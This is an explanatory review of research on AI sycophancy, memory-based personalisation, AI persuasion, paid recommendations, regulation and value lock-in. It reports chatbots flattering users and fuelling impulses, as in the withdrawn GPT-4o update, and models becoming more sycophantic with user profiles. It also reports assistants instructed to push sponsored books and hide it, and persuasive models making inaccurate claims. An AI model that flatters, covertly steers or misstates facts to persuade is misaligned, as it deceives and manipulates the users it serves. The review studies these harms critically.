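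Sycophancy also has causes other than reward. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small models from different stages of training on multiple-choice questions. Models with only pre-training already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and shifted further for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. But when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," they mostly kept their answer. Models with post-training changed theirs far more often. On the questions they had been least certain about, the released versions usually changed more than half of their correct answers.

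In one family of models, giving in was most common after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Preference training then reduced it. In another family, it increased at every stage of training. A developer who changed only the reward might therefore miss part of the problem.

### Profiles that make agreement easier

A user model gives an assistant more to agree with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages, each written to draw undeserved agreement from a model talking to a particular invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else changed the rate little.

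The effect shrank to 3.9 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message. A long conversation by itself lowered the rate by 1.5 points if it was about science and mathematics, but raised it by about 2 points if it revealed a person's character and circumstances. The rate rose even when the message had been written for someone else.

Because each message suited one invented person, the matching profile may have worked partly by making the claim more believable. If a profile mentions 20 years of running, a model has some reason to defer to that person about training. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, provide evidence less open to this objection. They recorded two weeks of ordinary chatbot use by 38 American students, who averaged 90 messages each. They then gave models these recorded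 chats along with personal dilemmas that other people had posted on Reddit, and used another model to judge whether the replies found any fault with the person asking.

A memory profile drawn from the student's conversations raised sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even when the earlier conversation was synthetic and unrelated to the student, so length or conversational tone can also have an effect.

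The students also compared explanations of political topics that models wrote with and without access to their conversations. Access made the explanations reflect a student's views more closely only when the model could infer those views accurately, which GPT-4.1 Mini did for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 did for 45%. More accurate inference of users' views may therefore make this mirroring worse.

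Memory systems can cause trouble by retrieving too much. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) gave several models memories of long conversations, then asked questions containing false statements related to the user's interests. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to the false statement, GPT-4o mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the memory system. The systems often retrieved irrelevant memories, and across the benchmark the models' attention to the memories was more than twice their attention to the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse.

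These experiments show that developers can increase sycophancy after training just by adding a memory feature. They measured what models wrote, so they can't show whether anyone's beliefs or values changed.

### What happened in products, and what developers changed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

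OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company went ahead because users in trials had rated it well. This is the best evidence from a deployed system that optimising for users' approval can produce sycophancy, but it comes from the company's own explanation. The update also combined several changes, so the effect of the ratings alone is unclear. OpenAI did not report whether the flattery changed what users wanted.

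Meta deliberately optimised the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long randomised trials, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. People may have chatted more because the characters had improved or because they had become better at keeping people talking, and usage counts can't show which.

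The main reward in Meta's training came from trained raters. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to select examples for the next round of training. This is more cautious than rewarding the chatbot directly for users' reactions, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Shapira and colleagues show that repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring answers also amplifies whatever raises the score.

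After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training and the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to steer the model away from sycophancy. Profiles had only small effects on GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, which suggests that developers can make models much less sensitive to them, although neither study shows which changes in training were responsible. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward when a model agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. This requires software that can reliably recognise agreement, which is hard to detect when an answer endorses a belief only through what it emphasises.

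Changing the instructions is easier but can go too far. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved support. An instruction to be factual made every model less sycophantic. But it also made models withhold deserved support more often, and the increase was significant in seven of the eight across all 500 conversations. About half of the new failures were severe. Testing only a model's first reply would have missed the 94% of sycophantic failures that came later in the conversation.

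## Deliberate manipulation through an assistant that knows its user

A developer, an advertiser or a government may want an assistant to change its user, though training can also reward this when nobody wants it. Suppose the woman with the job offer asks for advice from an assistant supplied by her employer, which hopes she will accept. The employer could instruct the assistant to present promotions favourably, or choose a model trained to do so. A removals company could pay for the assistant to recommend it when she asks about moving. Anyone with access to her stored profile might learn that she worries about money and have the assistant emphasise the salary. So far, experiments suggest that instructions and training matter much more than the profile.

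### Steering through instructions

Most assistants follow standing instructions that users never see. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. People noticed because the replies were out of place. If the change had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

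Governments can also influence what assistants say. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". Neither case shows whether anyone's opinions changed, but there is experimental evidence that assistants can change them. For example, in political experiments described in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, talking with an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between candidates by more than video advertisements typically do.

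### How much a profile adds

The best-known evidence that a profile helps an AI persuade someone comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes, against GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

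Compared with a human opponent who had no personal data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The paper also reports that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when it and humans were not equally persuasive. This is the same result in another form:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

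The 81.2% figure is an estimate from a statistical model, not a count of debates won. It also doesn't measure how much the profile helped, because GPT-4 might have beaten people without one. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites the figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

Giving GPT-4 the profile raised the odds by an estimated 48.7% compared with GPT-4 without it, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. The original paper called this difference significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error and changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the profile helped GPT-4, and the profile didn't detectably help human debaters either.

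*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study that could detect even a small benefit from personalisation. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. The simplest of several personalisation methods gave the model the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others also used nine demographic and political details in training.

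| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to argue from facts, compared with basic instructions to persuade | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | 3.50 |

No method of personalisation added more than one point. Someone who wanted to influence people's political views would therefore gain more from choosing and training the model than from collecting personal details about them.

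These gains often came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuaded people.

### Why the findings differ

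The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the confidence interval in the debating experiment includes a very small benefit. If the profile did help more in that experiment, one reason could be that GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage. With so little space, choosing the argument best suited to the listener would matter more than in a nine-minute conversation, where a model can try many. People also reveal what concerns them as they talk, so a model that starts without a profile soon learns some of what one would contain. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

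A profile of the recipient should help more with a single message than in a conversation, where the persuader can learn from the replies. In experiments with 1,788 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024). Later evidence is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic message.

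The accuracy of the profile may matter too. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than either kind. Errors in an assistant's profile of its user can therefore make it less effective at manipulation as well as less helpful.

### From opinions to money, and how long effects last

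People lose nothing by changing a rating on a survey, so researchers have also tested whether AI can persuade them to give away money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

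AI also moved political opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person and compared it with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' judgments of whether their partner had lied were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

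Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month.

### A stranger and a daily assistant

Participants in these experiments had no earlier relationship with the AI or person trying to persuade them. The woman with the job offer may have used her assistant every day for a year. It might have details of her father's illness, her savings and her last argument with her brother, which six demographic facts wouldn't reveal. She would come to it for help, without expecting it to argue for a side, and it could return to the subject whenever she did. The effect of one conversation fades, so repetition could matter a great deal, but none of these studies tested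 repeated attempts to persuade the same person of the same thing.

Assistants store the kind of information that such manipulation would require. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. The study found that ChatGPT had initiated most of the entries and that they often contained psychological or personal information.

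The experiment closest to daily use is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The assistant had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and neither for a control group. All three groups felt closer to the assistant as the days passed and became more receptive to its advice. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt or to how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a final task.

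Both personalised groups were less receptive to advice than the control group on the first day. The assistant with memory had instructions to personalise its replies, which may have put people off. Memory itself can't be the reason, because the assistant had nothing to remember yet. By the end, participants whose assistant had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than the control group did (d = 0.17), and the number of personal details they revealed had grown faster. The researchers did not correct these exploratory results for multiple comparisons. If they hold up, memory could gradually help an assistant learn more about its users and make them more willing to take its advice. But this assistant wasn't trying to steer anyone, so the experiment can't show what one with a hidden aim could achieve.

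### Correcting false beliefs

Persuasion by AI can also leave people with more accurate beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had been told to argue against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

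The AI responded to each person's own reasons for their belief, which are more useful to know than their age or education. However, the control group discussed an unrelated subject, so the experiment can't show how much this tailoring contributed. The effect may have lasted longer than effects on political opinions because evidence can refute a claim about who shot a president more easily than a view about taxation. The same ability can promote true or false beliefs, and Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper also cites research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

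### Paid recommendations and advertisements

Companies that run assistants can sell influence over what users buy. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested such influence with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to keep. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a random choice would be sponsored 20% of the time. Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought were promoted. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, with participants who noticed no bias scored as zero.

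| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

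Putting a book first in the chatbot's list made little difference to how many people chose it, but the share more than doubled when the researchers told the chatbot to sell the book. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, most people who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus kept it. They may have liked it well enough, since sponsored books were no worse than the others. The result might differ for an expensive or unsuitable product.

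Users can sometimes undo the steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user defeated sponsored recommendations in all twelve models tested, except where the product was harmful. But users need a reason to make the request, and in the e-book experiment, fewer than one in four participants in the persuasion conditions without labels noticed any bias.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, to adults on its free and cheapest plans, and has since expanded to countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads are labelled, stay separate from the answer and do not influence it. The company says it keeps ads away from health and politics and doesn't show advertisers anyone's chats. It uses the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads to choose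 which ones a person sees. Osmundson reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages.

*How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes buying two advertisements to see how the system worked. Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation in which they want their ads to appear. They can also upload email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. They can only target people on a list with more than 25,000 entries, which makes it difficult to single out one person.

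*ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that in the European Union, OpenAI's privacy policy requires users' consent before their past chats can be used for advertising. Without consent, users can still get generic advertisements based on the current chat, their location, the time and their device. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that past chats and memories are not used, but this description fits only the generic advertisements.

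If ChatGPT's answers really are independent of its advertisements, the advertisements resemble the placements that barely affected readers' choices. The effect could be much larger if a company let sponsors influence the answers. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that an assistant owes its user no fiduciary duty, the legal duty that requires a lawyer to put a client's interests first. OpenAI's promise offers some protection, but the company can change it.

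### What the law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Its main ban applies to an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
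4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of significant harm. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

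The harm threshold excludes many cases. The chatbot that hid its attempts to sell e-books might meet the first three conditions, but a badly chosen e-book is hardly significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is also not in itself harmful manipulation. It is unclear whether a changed vote would count as harm to anyone. The woman could argue that losing her father's last years was significant harm, but she would also have to show that she would have refused the promotion without the assistant.

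EU consumer law has a lower threshold and requires traders to disclose paid promotion. This would cover the e-books, but disclosure did little to protect the people who chose them.

Texas has had a narrower ban since January 2026. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The EU ban can apply to a system because of its effects, even without intent. The Texas ban would not cover attempts to influence a purchase, a lawful vote or the woman's decision about her job.

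*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, which a conflict of interest can breach even if it causes no harm. It identifies such a conflict when a developer profits from keeping people engaged and also controls the assistant's training, persona and memory. If the law recognised this duty, the woman could object to her employer's hidden instructions without proving what she would otherwise have decided.

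## What happens over years and across a population

Most experiments on AI influence last less than an hour, and few follow people for more than a few months. Over years, the influence can also affect later models, because developers train them partly on text that people wrote with the help of older ones. Suppose the woman with the job offer turns it down and describes this online as a "sacrifice" because her assistant called it that. If thousands of people do the same, the next model's training data will contain more evidence that people see moving home for a parent as a sacrifice, and the model will be more likely to suggest the word to somebody else.

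### Machine culture

Researchers who study cultural evolution treat a recipe or a slogan much as biologists treat an inherited trait. It has to arise, people have to pass it on, and it survives only if enough of them keep choosing it. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine culture* that AI now affects all three steps. Image generators produce new combinations, such as an avocado-shaped armchair. Chatbots pass on knowledge that people used to get from one another, and recommender systems influence which songs and opinions find an audience. The paper calls culture that machines generate or mediate "machine culture".

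The board game Go is a clear example of AI making a culture more varied. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but they improved quickly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's ideas and also began to play moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had used. But AlphaGo found its new moves by playing against itself, and players could check that the moves were good because Go has a clear winner. An assistant learns about family duty almost entirely from people, and no clear result shows whether a new idea about it is good.

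The circle doesn't depend on retraining. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) distinguishes it from model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output gradually loses the rarer parts of what it had learned. A phrase from a chatbot can spread through an office because colleagues read it in one another's reports, even if no developer collects those reports to train a model. People still filter what spreads, because somebody has to keep the phrase at each step.

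People may also change their behavior when they think they are training an AI. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis that used a bargaining game. Players could reject an unfair split of money at a cost to themselves. Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair splits more often, and kept doing so later when no AI was involved. Data from such people would make a population look stricter about fairness than it was before the training.

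### A model of values that move

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put the circle into equations. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their model, from July 2026, gives every person a personal assistant. It represents values as numbers. For the woman with the job offer, one number might be the weight she gives to living near her family. Three quantities matter:

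- $V$ is the value she holds now.
- $M$ is her assistant's estimate of that value, so it is part of the user model.
- $E$ is the value that would serve her best in her present environment.

The environment changes at a speed of $v$ per step. For example, $E$ might rise as her father grows frailer. The other two quantities then follow these rules, in which a dot means the change per step:

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V) \qquad\qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

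The assistant's estimate moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards her actual value. Her value moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the assistant's estimate, because its advice suits someone with that estimated value. Her value also moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards $E$, because she learns from experience. The full simulations add random changes and the influence of friends.

If $E$ keeps moving at a constant speed, $V$ and $M$ end up moving at the same speed, some distance behind. The second equation then gives $v = \lambda(V - M)$, so the assistant's estimate trails her value by $v/\lambda$. Substituting this into the first equation gives the distance between her value and the one that would serve her best:

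$$E - V = \frac{(\alpha + \lambda)\,v}{\lambda w}$$

Tomašev and colleagues use $v = 0.002$, $w = 0.05$, and $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ by default. The table shows what happens when $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ change. Dividing the lag by $v$ gives the number of steps she is behind.

| Pull of the assistant (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.04 | 20 |
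| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 24 |

Even without AI she is 20 steps behind, because learning takes time. An assistant with the default settings doubles this lag, and one with a strong pull multiplies it by six. An assistant that learns quickly does little harm, because it pulls her towards a value close to the one she already holds.

Sudden changes follow the same pattern. Suppose her father has a stroke and $E$ jumps. In the long run, the remaining gap halves about every 14 steps without pull from the assistant, every 32 steps with the default settings, and every 89 steps if $\alpha$ is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call the danger value lock-in, a state in which people's values stop adapting because the systems they rely on keep returning them to earlier ones. But they prove that the gap always closes eventually after a single shock, so in the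 basic model lock-in means a long delay.

Two of their extensions lengthen the delay. In one, the assistant also filters what she learns about the world, so part of what she takes for experience is the assistant's old picture of her. If this applies to half of what she learns, the default lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. In the other, the environment partly follows what people value, as laws and institutions do. If the environment's responsiveness equals $w$, social change runs at half its outside speed without AI, a third with the default settings and a seventh with an $\alpha$ of 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

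### The trust trap

In the model, a user can keep using an outdated assistant because she judges it only by how well it matches her. The probability that she uses it is $e^{-\gamma (V-M)^2}$, where $\gamma$ is 5 by default. The gap $V-M$ is $v/\lambda$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the gap is 0.02 and she uses the assistant 99.8% of the time, whether her lag is 0.08 or 0.24. In this "trust trap", she and her assistant both fall behind but stay close together, and she takes the closeness as a sign that the assistant is serving her well.

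Sycophancy makes a mismatch harder to see. The model represents sycophancy by a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the squared gap by $1 - s$ to get the squared gap she perceives. If the assistant learned ten times more slowly, the gap would be 0.2 and she would use the assistant 82% of the time. With $s$ at 0.9, she would use it 98% of the time.

The trap is plausible, but the model's main equations leave out the step in which heavier use leads to stronger influence. In these equations, how often a user relies on the assistant affects how well her tasks turn out, because the assistant acts on its old estimate of her values, but it doesn't affect $\alpha$. A user who gave up her assistant would still be pulled just as hard, and sycophancy leaves her lag unchanged.

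### What the model takes for granted

The most contestable assumption is that some set of values fits the environment best, and that moving towards it is an improvement. This makes sense for a norm such as how to greet people during an epidemic. It makes much less sense for the woman's choice between her career and her father, where nothing could measure how far she is from the correct answer. If a society came to despise a minority, $E$ would shift to match, and the model would score people who refused to follow as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that an assistant which held people to their earlier values could then protect them. They propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user is far from $E$, but this runs into the same difficulty because it requires some way to estimate $E$.

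The basic model also assumes that an assistant pulls its user only towards the user's own past, so the proof that any constant pull does harm when the environment keeps changing is unsurprising. But the best-documented influences pull users in other directions. People who talked through a dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini moved towards personal goals, whatever their priorities had been, and opinionated autocomplete moved writers towards the opinion the researchers had chosen.

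The model's default values were chosen rather than estimated from data on people, and its steps don't correspond to days or years, so a lag of 40 steps is not a forecast. Experiments support one part of the model, since memory profiles made several assistants mirror their users more, but the experiments didn't test whether this mirroring kept users' values from changing. The equations are mainly useful for working out which quantities matter. They suggest that how quickly an assistant revises its picture of a user matters about as much as how persuasive it is.

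### Held to one's own past, or drawn towards one culture

Over the long run, an assistant that adapts closely to each user may keep people from changing, while one that treats everybody alike may draw them all towards the same culture. The latter would be a form of value drift, a gradual change in values that people did not choose and may not notice.

An extension by Tomašev and colleagues covers the second case by adding a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. The assistant's estimate becomes a mixture of these and the user's own. Suppose two communities have no contact with each other, their best values are +1 and −1, and the developer's are at 0. If the assistant gives the developer's values and the user's equal weight and the other settings stay at their defaults, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them. Assistants that learn from one another's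 output can have a similar effect.

Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Closer personalisation would weaken the pull towards the developer's values, but it would also reflect more of each person's past back to them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that personalisation replaces one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each user. The two risks can also combine if everyone moves towards the same values and then stays there.

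### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" more broadly, for a state in which a set of ideas becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade. They hypothesize that the feedback loop between people and AI will eventually lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs.

The mechanism is double counting. In the mathematical model, $n$ people and one AI estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person gathers evidence and tells the AI their opinion, and the AI combines the opinions and reports back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion. For example, a man who tells a chatbot that a diet works, and later hears the same from its successor, is partly hearing his own opinion.

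Let $a$ be the AI's trust in each person and $h$ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. The group is certain to end up wrong if

$$n\,a\,h > 1$$

and certain to reach the truth otherwise. Above the threshold, confidence builds on itself faster than new evidence can correct it. With 100 people, it is enough for $a$ and $h$ to be slightly above 0.1.

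A chatbot with a billion users would not necessarily cause lock-in, because $a$ may shrink as $n$ grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each voice less in a larger crowd. If an AI gives its users a combined weight of 1, then $na = 1$ and lock-in requires $h > 1$, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Participants who followed four-fifths of a chatbot's wrong answers came close to that, but only on puzzles. The model leaves out conversation between people and any knowledge the AI has from other sources.

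Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in text. The language model GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for the young, and an authority that summarised their opinions and broadcast the result. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme rather than in the middle. This is weak evidence about real people, who have friends, memories and reasons to disagree. One model played every part, and its instructions specified how much to trust the authority.

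The team looked for evidence from actual use in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that gave access to OpenAI's models. After removing messages that looked automated, they extracted the concepts that users mentioned over a year and selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts in a tree of related ideas. If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after each switch to a model version trained on newer data.

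The evidence for the first prediction was mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The second prediction had stronger support. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches with data, though other measures gave conflicting results for one of them. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

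Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. There are only three dates, and other changes around the same time could have contributed. The messages also show what people discussed with a chatbot, which isn't the same as what they believed, since someone who stops asking about religion may have found a better place to discuss it.

### AI's vocabulary in writing

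Changes in language are much easier to measure, because language models overuse certain words, the best known being "delve". In writing, though, such words can become more common either because people paste in AI text or because they have started to write that way themselves.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.2 million papers using 379 words that had become unusually common. In December 2025, for instance, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 would have led to 33%. Even if every abstract that involved AI contained the word, the share of such abstracts would have to be at least

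$$\frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 25\%$$

Using many words at once brings the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The 89% includes any paper with signs of AI help somewhere in it, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote 89% of the text.

The method attributes the whole excess to AI editing. It would count a scientist who had picked up the words and typed them herself as an AI user, and miss one who used AI but deliberately avoided them. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but expect them to matter less than direct editing. That seems reasonable, since surveys of researchers also find widespread AI use.

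They also found that before 2023, authors in countries where most people are not native English speakers used the marker words much less than authors in English-speaking countries, but by 2025 the two groups used them about equally often. This convergence in language may have helped many scientists get a fair reading, but it gives little evidence about whether their ideas have converged.

The shift also appears in other languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate that 41.9% of Korean abstracts were AI-assisted in 2025 and 72.1% in 2026. Tests with AI-edited abstracts suggest that light polishing alone could not have produced the change. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini complete half-sentences from news articles published before ChatGPT, then compared its endings with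 the real ones to find the words it overused in each language. The overused words were similar across languages, and verbs meaning "emphasise" ranked near the top in 24 of the 34.

Juzek then compared news from 2020–21 with news from 2023–24. The 20 words the model most overused in each language became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, including German (up 70.8%) and English (up 25.5%), but fell by more than a fifth in Persian, Japanese and Korean. The mix of news sites changed from year to year, which may explain some of these differences. The comparison words help to rule out a general change in vocabulary, but the data don't show whether a journalist or a chatbot chose a word such as "emphasise".

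*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of the main conference on human–computer interaction, and its findings contradict the idea that AI is making writing uniform. The prose became denser, but its vocabulary became more varied. Words typical of AI peaked around 2024 and then faded. Phrases shared between papers, the most direct sign of convergence, became more common from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and were back at their historical level by 2026. The study uses timing to separate AI from other causes, and the timing suggests that AI sped up a change already under way. It covers only one field, whose researchers know more about these tools than most people do.

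### AI's vocabulary in speech

Studying unscripted speech avoids the problem of pasted AI text. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared episodes of 17 conversational science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, about 22 million words in total. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. Synonyms of the AI words showed no overall change. The increase is real but modest, and many of the words are rare in speech; "delve" occurred only a few dozen times in each period.

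Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used far more data. The current version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts up to April 2026, after software removed episodes that sounded scripted. To estimate how the use of each word ChatGPT favoured would have changed without ChatGPT, they combined other words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided and whose use had followed the same path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose. "Delve" showed no such increase in sports podcasts.

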